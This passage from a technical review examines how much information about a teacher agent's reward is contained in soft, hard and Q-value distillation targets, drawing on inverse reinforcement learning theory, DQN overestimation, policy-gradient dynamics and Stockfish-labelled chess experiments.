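The soft targets supply the advantages A(s,a) but no information about V. The observer can assign any value to each state, and the formula will produce a reward that fits the targets perfectly.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for teachers that maximise reward plus a bonus for the entropy of their policy, with weight λ. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes π the optimal policy and v its value function:

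r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

They also give a count that leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers unknown, one for each state. By this count, soft targets for the radio controller with 28 options determine 27 of every 28 numbers. This fraction understates the loss, because the missing number is the one that connects each state to the other states.

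Economists reached the same result earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces it to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on people who choose repeatedly among a few options. In their model, each option's payoff includes a random part that the person sees but the economist doesn't. Kang proves that, for a suitable distribution of the random part, the person makes each choice with the same probability as an agent that receives an entropy bonus. So even knowing the probabilities perfectly doesn't show why an agent sometimes chooses an inferior action.

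Rusu and colleagues used slightly different soft targets, a softmax of ordinary Q-values with no entropy bonus. Skalse and colleagues showed that both kinds of target lack exactly the same information, but the observer still needs to know which kind a target is. A teacher with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would take the detour 71.4% of the time instead of 69.0%, because its Q-values also include some expected bonus from the far room. An observer who mistook these probabilities for a softmax of ordinary Q-values would infer that the detour itself gives a reward of about 0.11.

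### Two rewards with the same soft targets

Filling in a different state value amounts to potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It assigns a number, the potential Φ(s), to each state and changes the reward as follows:

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential is zero once the game has ended. The agent's reward rises by a state's discounted potential when it enters the state and falls by the state's potential when it leaves, so these changes cancel out over a whole game, apart from the potential of the starting state. Every Q-value and state value falls by Φ(s), which leaves the advantages unchanged.

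Suppose the far room has a potential of 2 and the start a potential of 0. The original reward, which pays late, then turns into one that pays early:

| | Late reward | Early reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Detour | 0 | 1.8 |
| Collect | 2 | 0 |
| Skip | 0 | −2 |
| Q-values at the start (safe, detour) | 1, 1.8 | 1, 1.8 |
| Q-values in the far room (collect, skip) | 2, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Soft target at the start | 31.0%, 69.0% | 31.0%, 69.0% |
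| Soft target in the far room | 88.1%, 11.9% | 88.1%, 11.9% |

The early reward is positive when the agent sets out on the detour and negative if it then skips. Both rewards give the same soft targets in both states and the same total scores. "Safe" earns 1 under either reward, taking the detour and collecting earns 1.8, and taking the detour and skipping earns 0, which under the early reward is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2. Adding the exact score of every game to the soft targets would therefore not help an observer tell the two rewards apart, though a single Q-value from the far room would. Skalse and colleagues proved that scores counted from the start can never distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, provided the potential is zero in the starting states.

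The difference matters once the game changes, for example if the detour now ends the game immediately. The detour then yields 0 under the late reward, so "safe" is better, but 1.8 under the early reward, so the detour is better. Two teachers could thus produce the same soft targets in every state of the original game but make opposite choices after retraining in the new one.

Changing the discount can have the same effect. At a discount of 0.4, the detour is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 under the late reward, less than the reward for "safe", but still 1.8 under the early reward.

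Soft targets thus preserve preferences among the outcomes an agent can reach from one state. They show that collecting is worth 2 more than skipping, and that the detour followed by the best choice in the far room is worth 0.8 more than "safe". They do not show how good it is to be in the far room or at which step the reward arises, so an observer could not tell from them whether the teacher was rewarded for the item in the far room or for the trip itself.

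### Whole plans, and what hard targets leave out

Soft targets can be used to compare plans that pass through different states. A plan's expected score falls short of the best plan's by the sum of the discounted advantages of its actions. "Safe" falls short by 0.8, and taking the detour and then skipping falls short by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so "safe" is better under both rewards in the table.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that soft targets determine the order of all possible policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount stay the same. The observer can recover this order even with the wrong temperature, provided the error is the same in every state. Assuming a temperature of 2 instead of 1 doubles every inferred gap, to 1.6 and 4 here, and leaves the order intact. But if the far room's target came from a softmax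 at a temperature of 4 and the observer assumed 1 throughout, the gap there would appear to be 0.5 instead of 2. The plan that skips would then seem to fall short by only 0.45, and the observer would wrongly rank it above "safe".

Hard action targets show which action is at least as good as the others, but not by how much. In the example, the targets are "detour" at the start and "collect" in the far room. They imply that collecting gives at least as much reward as skipping, and that the detour's reward plus 0.9 times the value of the far room is worth at least as much as "safe". The targets would be the same whether the reward for "safe" was 1.79 or −1,000, so they don't show whether "safe" is better or worse than taking the detour and skipping.

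Skalse and colleagues describe the full set of rewards that share the same optimal actions. A reward r′ belongs to it if there is a function Ψ of the state, which serves as the new state value, such that

E[r′(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for the optimal actions and only for those. The observer can choose Ψ freely, as with soft targets, and can also choose how far each inferior action falls short. Only in a game with a single state and two actions, as Skalse and Abate show, do optimal actions always fix the order of all policies.

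Even this result assumes that the targets include every optimal action when there is a tie, whereas a typical hard target includes only one. A reward of zero everywhere then fits any set of hard targets, because it makes every action optimal. Cao and colleagues therefore conclude that an observer can say very little about the reward of an agent that always takes its best action.

These theorems treat the reward for each action in each state as a separate number. Someone who knows that a gold coin is worth the same wherever it lies can combine the inequalities from many states and learn much more. Hard targets from many versions of the fork game, with the coins in different places, could therefore reveal how all three coins rank in value.

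The results so far concern targets for every state. If the data consist only of an optimal teacher's own games, the reward in states the teacher never visits is almost unconstrained, since it only has to be low enough that going there doesn't become attractive. At the fork, a teacher that always goes left for 9 points reveals that the side room is worth less than 10, because 0.9 × 10 would make going right equally good. The side room could even contain a coin worth 100 if entering it carried a large enough penalty to cancel the gain. Skalse and colleagues contrast this with a teacher that samples its actions from a soft policy. Such a teacher sometimes takes every action, so with unlimited data an observer sees its policy in every reachable state. Experiments have to determine what happens with limited data, and with a student instead of an observer.

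### New dynamics can defeat even Q-values

The prediction that a teacher with the late reward would choose "safe" if the detour ended the game depends on the assumption that the detour gives a reward of 0 wherever it leads. Many rewards, such as those for reaching a goal, depend on the next state instead, and Q-values give only their average.

Suppose an action spins a wheel that sends the agent to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and has an expected reward of 5. The reward might be 5 in either room, 10 for red and 0 for blue, or 0 for red and 10 for blue. All three produce the same Q-values. Skalse and colleagues call a change from one to another S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. If the wheel always stopped at red, the expected reward would be 5, 10 or 0, respectively.

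They proved that this can happen after the slightest change. Choose any expected reward for the new dynamics, and there is a reward that agrees with all the old Q-values and produces it, wherever the new probabilities differ from the old ones. Let red pay x and blue pay y, and suppose that the chance of red rises from 50% to 51%. An observer who wanted the expected reward to rise from 5 to 100 would have to solve two equations:

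0.50x + 0.50y = 5

0.51x + 0.49y = 100

The solution is x = 4,755 and y = −4,745. Such equations always have a solution, because the two sets of probabilities are never multiples of each other. Soft and hard action targets have the same ambiguity, because they can be computed from the Q-values. Skalse and Abate also prove that a target unaffected by potential shaping, as soft and hard action targets are, can't guarantee the right behaviour at any other discount, however close, unless the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next.

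The proof and its most dramatic consequences rely on allowing rewards of any size. If the observer knows that each spin gives a reward between 0 and 10, the expected reward after the change to 51% must lie between 4.9 and 5.1. The range is often known. For example, the DQN of Mnih and colleagues received only rewards between −1 and 1 in training. Transitions that could not happen before remain a problem even when the range is known. In the original game the detour never led straight to the end, so if the reward depends on the next state, the Q-values contain no information about the reward for that transition. The theorem is thus a strong argument against guarantees, but a weaker one against predictions about small changes when the range of the reward is known.

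### What would fill the gap

The state value is the most convenient addition to a soft target because it is the only unknown in the formula of Cao and colleagues. An observer who has both the policy and its value function can therefore compute the reward exactly. A student that copies both outputs of an actor-critic teacher, as in the baseline of *Proximal Policy Distillation*, in principle receives as much information about the reward as one that copies Q-values. In the example, the soft target lacks two numbers, the values of the start and the far room. The start is worth 1.8 under both rewards, while the far room is worth 2 under the late reward and 0 under the early one. If the teacher was trained with an entropy bonus, the critic's estimate would have to include the bonus for the reward to be recovered this way.

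Economists use a different addition, the reward of one action in each state. In a well-known study of bus maintenance by the economist John Rust, this action is to replace the engine, at a cost that the model takes as given. Kang sets out the method for an entropy bonus of weight 1. Let b be the action in each state whose reward is known to be zero. Its Q-value is then just the discounted value of the next state, and it also equals V(s) + ln π(b|s), so

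V(s) = γ E[V(s′)] − ln π(b|s)

where s′ is the state that follows b. This equation has exactly one solution for V, and the other Q-values and rewards follow from it. If an observer of such a teacher knows that skipping pays nothing, the far room must be worth −ln 0.119, or about 2.13 including the entropy bonus. With "safe" known to pay 1, the reward for the detour then comes out at 0, as it should.

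Kang describes the fixed reward as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true for behaviour in the original game, but to predict behaviour in a changed game, the observer must know the actual value of that reward. An observer who arbitrarily set the reward for skipping to −2 would recover the early reward and predict the wrong choice.

Some methods try to separate the reward from the potential using behaviour alone. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell an expert's steps from a learner's, and builds the classifier's score from a reward part and a potential part. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely and the dynamics are deterministic, the score equals ln π(a|s), the advantage that a soft target already provides. The reward part is correct only if, in addition, the true reward depends only on the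 state and the possible transitions connect the states in a suitable way.

### Two teachers with the same reward

A second teacher can make up for missing state values. Suppose another agent learned the same game with a discount of 0.4. Under the late reward, the detour would be worth 0.8 and the other option 1, so the agent's soft target at the start would give the detour 45.0%. Under the early reward, the detour would be worth 1.8 and the other option still 1, so the target would give the detour 69.0%. The observer could then tell which reward is the true one.

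Cao and colleagues proved that two such policies usually determine the reward, up to one constant added across all states and actions, if the teachers share that reward but have different discounts or dynamics. With n states and k actions, the teachers' two unknown value functions contain 2n unknowns, and setting the two formulas for the reward equal gives nk equations. These equations are enough if the actions differ sufficiently in their effects.

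Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this requirement into a test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer arranges the dynamics and discounts of both teachers in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations it represents. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. They tried the method on a 100-square grid where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. The observer could recover the reward from two teachers with the same discount if this happened 40% of the time for one and 20% for the other. The observer could also recover it from two teachers with the same dynamics and different discounts.

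In some environments, no number of teachers is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues added a wind to the grid that pushed the agent in a random direction. The agent can't influence the wind, so a bonus it receives whenever the wind blows north doesn't affect its choices, and no teacher's behaviour can reveal whether the bonus exists. For the same reason, predicting behaviour doesn't require knowing about the bonus. The reward inferred from four teachers that had experienced different wind patterns was still wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new pattern.

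The safe-or-detour game has a small gap of the same kind. Adding the same amount to both rewards at the start never changes a choice, because no action leads back there. Two discounts can't determine that amount, but they are enough to determine what an agent should do if the detour ends the game.

Rolland and colleagues found a similar result in a model of a company that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. With 400 states, full identification required a rank of 799, and the data from two teachers gave only 552. The reward they recovered still predicted behaviour correctly in a third setting with much larger random changes. The same incomplete data were enough to recover the reward exactly when they also assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and the cost of investment.

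Ordinary distillation has only one teacher per task, so this solution would mean training another. One teacher can be enough if it has a deadline. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from a single policy that changes as time runs out, provided that the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the reward at the deadline, and the possible sequences of actions are varied enough. The policy with five steps left and the policy with one step left then serve as two teachers.

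### Recent work on the remaining ambiguity

Since 2025, researchers have studied how to choose among the rewards that fit and how much the choice matters. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) starts from Cao and colleagues' formula for games with a time limit and favours rewards with a simple structure, such as sparse rewards, which are zero for most actions.

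Choosing the sparsest reward that fits the soft targets would not identify a single reward in the safe-or-detour game. It would correctly rule out the early reward, which has three non-zero entries to the late reward's two. But four other rewards that fit the targets also have two. One of them gives −0.8 for "safe", −2 for "skip" and zero otherwise. If the detour ended the game, two of these five rewards would make "safe" the better choice, two would make the detour better, and one would make them equal. Choosing the sparsest reward may work better in large games where rewards are rare.

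An observer who sees only a teacher's actions has to estimate their probabilities from how often the teacher takes each one. After 100 visits to the start of the example game, the estimate of 69% would typically be off by about five percentage points, and the inferred gap of 0.8 by about 0.2. A soft target gives the probabilities directly, which is an advantage of distillation data over ordinary demonstrations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works out how errors in an estimated policy affect the inferred reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n for n recorded games, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their error measure excludes differences between rewards that don't affect the teacher's behaviour. More games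 make the estimated advantages more precise but don't reveal the missing state values. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also extends the result on potential shaping from finite games to continuous states and actions, such as the positions and forces of a robot arm.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the ambiguity matters for a particular task. They choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the data, whereas most methods pick one such reward and treat it as the true one. The larger this worst-case loss, the less informative the data are for the task.

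Their measure can compare the three kinds of target in the version of the example where the detour ends the game. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state and the action, that the reward for collecting is never negative, and that the reward for skipping is never positive. With soft targets, the far room's potential must then lie between 0 and 2. If "safe" yields 1, the detour yields between 0 and 1.8, so choosing "safe" loses at most 0.8 and choosing the detour loses at most 1. Taking the detour with probability 4/9 minimizes the largest possible average loss, which is then about 0.44. With Q-value targets, the observer knows both rewards, so the loss is zero. With hard action targets, the loss is unbounded because they don't limit the difference between "safe" and the detour in either direction.

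## Do real teachers output the preferences that the theory assumes?

The theorems assume that a teacher outputs exact Q-values or an exact softmax of them. A trained network's outputs are estimates, and training mainly improves the ones that affect the score. An agent will take the gold as long as its estimates for silver and bronze are lower, and how much lower hardly matters. But a student copies the values or probabilities of all three actions. How well these represent preferences depends on the algorithm that trained the teacher.

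### Why a DQN overestimates

A DQN's training target uses the largest of its estimates for the next state, which tends to be too high even if the estimates are right on average. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) calculate this bias for a state with m equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The largest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average.

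Suppose that going right at the fork led to a room with ten doors, each worth 4 points. The true Q-value of going right would be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. With errors of up to one point in the teacher's estimates, the highest of the ten estimates would average 4.82, and the estimated Q-value of going right would average about 4.34. The passage on the left has only one way forward, so its estimated value has no such bias. The teacher would therefore understate the advantage of going left.

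New data can correct such errors, but unevenly. Early in training, the share of random actions falls to 10%. In an Atari game with 18 actions, the agent then takes each inferior action about once in 180 choices. If an overestimate is large enough to make an inferior action look best, the agent takes that action, gets less than it expected and lowers the estimate. A smaller overestimate, or an underestimate, doesn't change the agent's choice, so the agent collects little new data to correct it. Errors in the ranking of rejected actions can therefore outlast errors about the chosen one.

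Sparse data cause overestimation even without noise. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted polynomials to the true values of ten actions at a few sampled states. More flexible polynomials matched every sample but were less accurate between samples, and the maximum over the ten actions overestimated the true value by more.

### How large the errors are in Atari games

To measure the bias, van Hasselt and colleagues compared a DQN's average estimate for its best action with the discounted reward it then collected. The estimates were too high in all 49 games tested, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's score fell as the estimates grew enormously during training. In Pong, the DQN played optimally despite slight overestimation. A uniform overestimate would have been harmless, so the harm comes from errors that differ between actions or states.

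Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the best next action and an older copy of the network to estimate its value. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. When games began at positions taken from human play, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. Some of the original errors must therefore have affected the agent's choices.

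Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates Q-values in 56 of 57 Atari games, because the older copy of the network shares many of the current one's errors. They trained two sets of Q-values, each of which supplies the value of the action that the other selects. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47. With two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low and the overall gain in score was 23% instead of 31%, so reducing overestimation doesn't always improve play.

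Both groups compared predictions with the returns from the agent's own play, which consists almost entirely of the actions it ranked highest. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the values of rejected actions, which distinguish a soft or Q-value target from a hard one.

A Q-value can also be a poor forecast of future reward and still contain nearly the right immediate reward. The formula for recovering the immediate reward subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value, so much of the overestimation cancels. With a discount of 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the recovered reward at every step adds up to an error of 1 in the Q-value. Q-value targets therefore record rewards along the teacher's usual path more accurately than measurements of overestimation suggest. Away from that path, the teacher has had little training to keep the error at each step small.

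### When the gap is smaller than the error

The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, illustrate it with an agent that can repeatedly eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of sending the agent to a bad state for good. Abstaining gives no reward. They set the value of the bad state so that eating is worse than abstaining by a small amount ε. An error of just over ε in the estimates is enough to make the agent eat at every opportunity, which is the worst possible policy.

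The gap in this example also measures only the effect of eating once, because the optimal Q-value of eating assumes that the agent abstains from then on. Always eating is worse than abstaining by ε/(1 − γ/2), or nearly 2ε when the discount γ is close to 1. An Atari agent can often undo a mistake at its next step, a fraction of a second later. Its soft target may therefore give similar probabilities to steering towards a hazard and steering away, even if hitting the hazard would greatly reduce its return.

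Bellemare and colleagues tried to make agents more robust by widening the gaps. One of their methods, advantage learning, changes the DQN's training target to

r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − α[max Q(s,b) − Q(s,a)]

where b ranges over the actions in the present state. The last term is zero for the best action and lowers the value of the others. Across 60 Atari games, advantage learning scored significantly higher than the standard DQN in 37 and lower in one. The median improvement was 8.4% and the mean 27.0%. In one recorded episode of Space Invaders, the gaps were much larger than the standard DQN's, and the state values were lower and more realistic.

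In theory, the change leaves the best action the same, so the higher scores suggest that ordinary DQNs often rank close actions wrongly. This agrees with Rusu and colleagues' explanation for the poor results of squared error. The evidence is indirect, though, because neither Bellemare and colleagues nor van Hasselt and colleagues measured the error in individual gaps.

An observer also must know which of these methods trained the teacher. If advantage learning converges, every gap is 1/(1 − α) times its true size, or ten times for an α of 0.9. This has the same effect on soft targets as dividing the temperature by ten, so it preserves the order of all policies. But an observer who applied the usual reward formula to the Q-values would underestimate the reward for every inferior action. Another of these methods widens the gap only for actions that can leave the agent in the same state. The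 factor then varies between actions, so an observer who didn't know this could also get the order of policies wrong.

### Why a policy gradient need not produce advantages

An actor-critic teacher doesn't learn its logits as estimates of anything. The policy gradient raises or lowers them to increase the expected reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse the simplest case, in which every action in every state has its own logit θ(s,a) and the gradient is exact:

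∂V/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s,a)/(1 − γ)

Here V is the expected reward from the start, and d(s) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s. How fast a logit moves therefore depends on the advantage, how often the agent visits the state, and how likely it already is to take the action.

In a game with one state and three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94% has an average reward of 0.149. In the first update, the best action's logit rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.149) = 0.0085 times the learning rate, and the second-best action's by 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.149) = 0.038 times the learning rate, so the second-best action's lead over the best one grows. If the agent starts with 5% for the best action and 1% for the second-best, the best action's lead grows instead. Mei and colleagues use these two starting points to show how differently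 training can proceed. Early in training, the probabilities may therefore reflect the initial policy more than the rewards.

They prove that the best action's probability approaches 1, and that the loss of expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The logits never settle, because a softmax gives an action a probability of exactly 1 only if its logit is infinitely far above the others. *Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (2023) describes the same problem and avoids it by adding a regularisation term, which changes the objective. Without such a term, the difference between two log-probabilities depends partly on how long training lasted.

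The probabilities of inferior actions don't converge to a softmax of their values either. Late in training, an inferior action loses probability at a rate that depends on its current probability times its shortfall in reward. Actions with a larger product become less likely relative to the others until the products are about equal. If the fork were a single choice between payoffs of 9, 8 and 4.5, silver would fall short by 1 and bronze by 4.5, so after very long training silver would be about 4.5 times as likely as bronze. In a softmax at temperature 1, it would be 33 times as likely.

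Real agents estimate the gradient from sampled actions, so their updates depend partly on chance. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) studies how quickly an algorithm commits to an action that it samples repeatedly. Some algorithms, including the natural policy gradient, can commit so fast that they never sample the better actions again. The ordinary softmax policy gradient reacts slowly enough to avoid this. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, limits how far each update can move the policy. It differs from both of these methods, so the results suggest a possible risk for PPO but don't show how large it is.

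### How an entropy bonus fixes the probabilities

A teacher that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus has a reason to stop short of certainty. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, use a slightly more general form, a penalty of weight τ on the KL divergence between the agent's policy π and a reference policy π₀. With a reference that gives all actions equal probability, the penalty is an entropy bonus up to a constant. The optimal policy then satisfies

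τ ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the *soft advantage*, so called because Q and V include the penalties the agent expects to incur later. Training raises an action's log-probability as long as its advantage outweighs the penalty, and stops when the two sides are equal. The initial policy affects how long this takes but not the result. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the policy approaches this optimum exponentially fast. The probabilities of a fully trained teacher therefore reflect its preferences, up to a constant in each state. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) also notes that the policy gradient leaves this constant undetermined.

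Common actor-critic algorithms use a simpler, one-step bonus that counts the entropy of the present choice but, as Schulman and colleagues point out, ignores how an action affects entropy at later steps. In the safe-or-detour game, an agent with a one-step bonus of weight 1 still skips 11.9% of the time in the far room, but gets no credit at the start for the entropy of that choice. It therefore values the far room at 1.76 and takes the detour 64.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% under the full bonus. An observer who assumed the full bonus would infer a reward of −0.33 for the detour, when the true reward is 0.

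In Schulman and colleagues' Atari experiments, agents trained with the full bonus scored as well as those trained with the one-step bonus, or slightly better. The bonus had a weight of 0.01, so an action whose advantage is 0.1 below the best should be about 22,000 times less likely than the best action, and one that is 0.5 below should be about 10²² times less likely. The agent will never try the second action, so it has no experience from which to learn the correct log-probability. With a bonus this small, the equality is credible only for actions nearly as good as the best.

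### What students copied from PPO and soft actor-critic teachers

Green and colleagues' PPO experiments show how well students reproduce an actor-critic's play. The table gives mean scores for networks with about a quarter of the teacher's parameters. The last column is for students that were distilled briefly and then trained on the game's rewards for 20 million steps.

| Game | Teacher | Reward only | Distillation only | Distillation, then reward |
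|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 277 | 166 | 248 | 309 |
| Enduro | 722 | 827 | 656 | 733 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,410 | 4,544 | 3,413 | 5,041 |
| Q*bert | 28,367 | 11,646 | 28,554 | 20,572 |
| Seaquest | 2,471 | 1,908 | 2,572 | 3,708 |

In all ten games, the students trained only by distillation scored within 17% of their teachers, even in Ms. Pac-Man and Enduro, where a network of the same size trained on reward alone beat the teacher. Distillation thus reproduced the teacher's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Further training on reward raised the students' average over the ten games from 94% to 100% of the teacher's score, but individual scores moved further from the teacher's, some above and some below. The same training raised the average for still smaller students from 85% to 89%.

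The targets in these experiments showed how often the teacher takes each action, but their log-probabilities aren't necessarily proportional to advantages. Green and colleagues also don't give an entropy weight for their teachers, which an observer would need to convert log-probabilities into advantages.

Soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the movements of a robot arm, includes the entropy of later choices in its values. In *Revisiting Distribution Matching for State-to-Vision Policy Distillation in Laparoscopic Robotic Manipulation*, Sheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used it to train teachers for five simulated surgical tasks. The teachers received the exact positions of objects, while the students worked from camera images. For each joint, the teacher's policy outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. In theory, a wide curve indicates that deviating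 from the mean lowers an action's value only slightly.

Students that matched only the mean succeeded in 76.9% of trials, averaged over the five tasks. Those that also matched the spread averaged 76.5% with the usual KL divergence, 72.3% with the reverse KL divergence, and 80.6% with the sum of the two. Students trained with the sum beat the mean-only students in every task, by 2 to 6 percentage points. But the losses also differ in how heavily they penalise errors in the mean, so the gain may not come from learning the spread. A bell curve also limits which preferences a teacher can express. If a needle can go around an obstacle on either side, a curve with a single peak can't represent both routes as good and the middle as bad.

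### Inferring a reward with the wrong model of the teacher

To infer a reward from a policy, an observer has to assume how the reward produced the policy. Skalse and Abate examine three assumptions: that the agent always acts optimally, that it maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, and that its policy is a softmax of the optimal Q-values. For each, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which the observer still draws correct conclusions about the reward when the actual policy differs from the assumed one. The conditions apply to every inference algorithm that makes the same assumption, however good the algorithm is.

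An observer who assumes a softmax can get the temperature wrong and still rank all policies correctly, as long as the error is the same in every state. A policy-gradient teacher without an entropy bonus generally breaks this condition, because its logits change faster in states it visits often. If it rarely reached the far room, the gap there might be 0.5 when it should be 2, even if the gap at the start was correct. The observer would then wrongly rank "safe" below the plan that skips.

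Inferring the assumption from the same behaviour doesn't help much. Skalse and Abate cite proofs that a method that learns the reward and the behavioural model together always has degenerate solutions. For instance, an agent that maximises a reward acts exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward. This is less of a problem in distillation than in the study of human behaviour, because experimenters usually know the teacher's algorithm, discount and entropy weight.

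Soft targets are easiest to interpret as preferences when the teacher was trained close to convergence with a known entropy bonus, large enough to keep it trying inferior actions. A DQN's soft targets are informative about differences in action value that clearly exceed its estimation error. The probabilities of a PPO teacher trained without an entropy bonus usually show which action it favours, but they are poor evidence of how much worse the others are. Experimenters can test any of these teachers in a simulator by returning to the same state many times, forcing each action in turn and letting the teacher play on. If the soft targets represent preferences as the theory assumes, the differences in average return between actions, including any entropy bonus, will be proportional to the differences in log-probability, with the same factor in every state.

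## Why did value targets lose on Atari and win in chess?

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used the chess program Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in about 530 million positions. They trained networks on these move values, on a single value for each position, or on the best move alone. The networks then played without looking more than one move ahead. Students that copied the best move came last, whereas on Atari the students trained with squared error on Q-values did.

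Stockfish is a classical engine that searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions, not a reinforcement-learning agent. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) contrasts this approach with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning from self-play. The chess result is therefore evidence about which targets a student learns from best, not about how good a trained agent's values are. Stockfish also separately evaluated each move it labelled, including blunders, whereas a DQN has little experience of the actions it rejects.

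### Three kinds of label for the same games

The positions came from games on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each position and another 50 on each legal move, and the move with the highest value became the best-move label. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, which Ruoss and colleagues converted into a percentage chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

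Move values are Q-value targets, position values are state values, and best moves are hard action targets. The move-value student takes a position and one move and estimates that move's value. To play, it rates every legal move and chooses the highest-rated one. The position-value student rates the position after each legal move and chooses the move that leads to the worst position for the opponent. The best-move student calculates a probability for every move at once.

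A position has about 29 legal moves on average, so a million games yielded 1.6 billion move values but only about 55 million position values and as many best moves. Students with 9 million parameters achieved these results:

| Target | Training examples | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move values | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | 63.0% | 0.259 |
| Position values | 55 million | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.215 |
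| Best move | 55 million | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.116 |

A student solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. The best-move student chose Stockfish's move almost as often as the position-value student but solved far fewer puzzles, perhaps because its mistakes were worse. As on Atari, hard targets don't distinguish small mistakes from serious ones.

The rank correlation, Kendall's tau, measures how well a student's order of all the legal moves agrees with Stockfish's. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. Ignoring ties, the move-value student's 0.259 means that it put about 63% of pairs of moves in the same order as Stockfish, and the best-move student's 0.116 means about 56%. The best-move student thus learned a little about the order of rejected moves from hard targets in many positions, as the fork game with changing coins would suggest. But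 even the move-value student reproduced Stockfish's order poorly. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move barely changed the correlation, so the short time spent on each label is probably not the main reason.

### The same number of examples

To find out how much of the lead came from having more examples, Ruoss and colleagues trained all three students again on 40 million examples each. They compared the students' playing strength in Elo points, a scale on which a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score about 64% against them.

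| Target | Lead over best-move student, same million games | Lead over best-move student, 40 million examples each |
|---|---|---|
| Move values | 492 | 252 |
| Position values | 257 | 264 |

When both students trained on the same number of examples, the 235-point lead of move values over position values disappeared. The position-value student was slightly better at puzzles and at finding the best move, and the move-value student kept its lead only in ranking. Having more examples therefore explains most of the advantage of move values. It can't explain the result on Atari, where each record already included the Q-values of all actions.

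The best-move student trailed by about 250 points in both cases. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because a best-move label discards the values of all the moves, and that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. They didn't test such soft action targets.

The students also differed in other ways, even with equal numbers of examples. Forty million move values label every legal move in only about 1.4 million positions, while 40 million best moves cover 40 million positions. Finding those best moves took Stockfish over a billion evaluations, so the best-move student lost even though its labels took the most computation. But the value students had an advantage during play because they ran the network about 30 times per turn. The position-value student also used the rules of chess to compute the position after each move. Some of the 250 points may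 therefore come from this extra computation.

### More positions or more values per position?

*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the same three targets with much less data. The students had 7 million parameters and also learned from Stockfish's labels.

| Target | Games | Examples | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
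| Move values | 10,000 | 17.4 million | 12.7% | 31.5% |
| Position values | 10,000 | 0.66 million | 12.2% | 21.5% |
| Best move | 10,000 | 0.66 million | 4.0% | 22.1% |
| Move values | 100,000 | 193 million | 24.3% | 39.8% |
| Position values | 100,000 | 6.6 million | 17.4% | 28.9% |
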